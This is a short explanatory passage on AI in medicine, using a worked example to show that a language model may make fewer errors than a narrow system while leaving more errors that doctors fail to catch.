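Both views can be right, because one is about how often a system fails and the other is about how often people notice. Suppose a narrow system gives wrong advice on 20 of 100 unusual patients and doctors catch 15 of the errors, leaving 5. If a language model gives wrong advice on only 8 of those patients but doctors catch 2 of the errors, 6 remain. The diagnostic results make it likely that broad knowledge reduces errors on rare diseases that doctors have already described, but they are much weaker evidence about diseases that appear after training. The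 evidence on how often doctors notice errors is indirect, because these tests measured how often models gave confident or invented answers, not how often doctors believed them.
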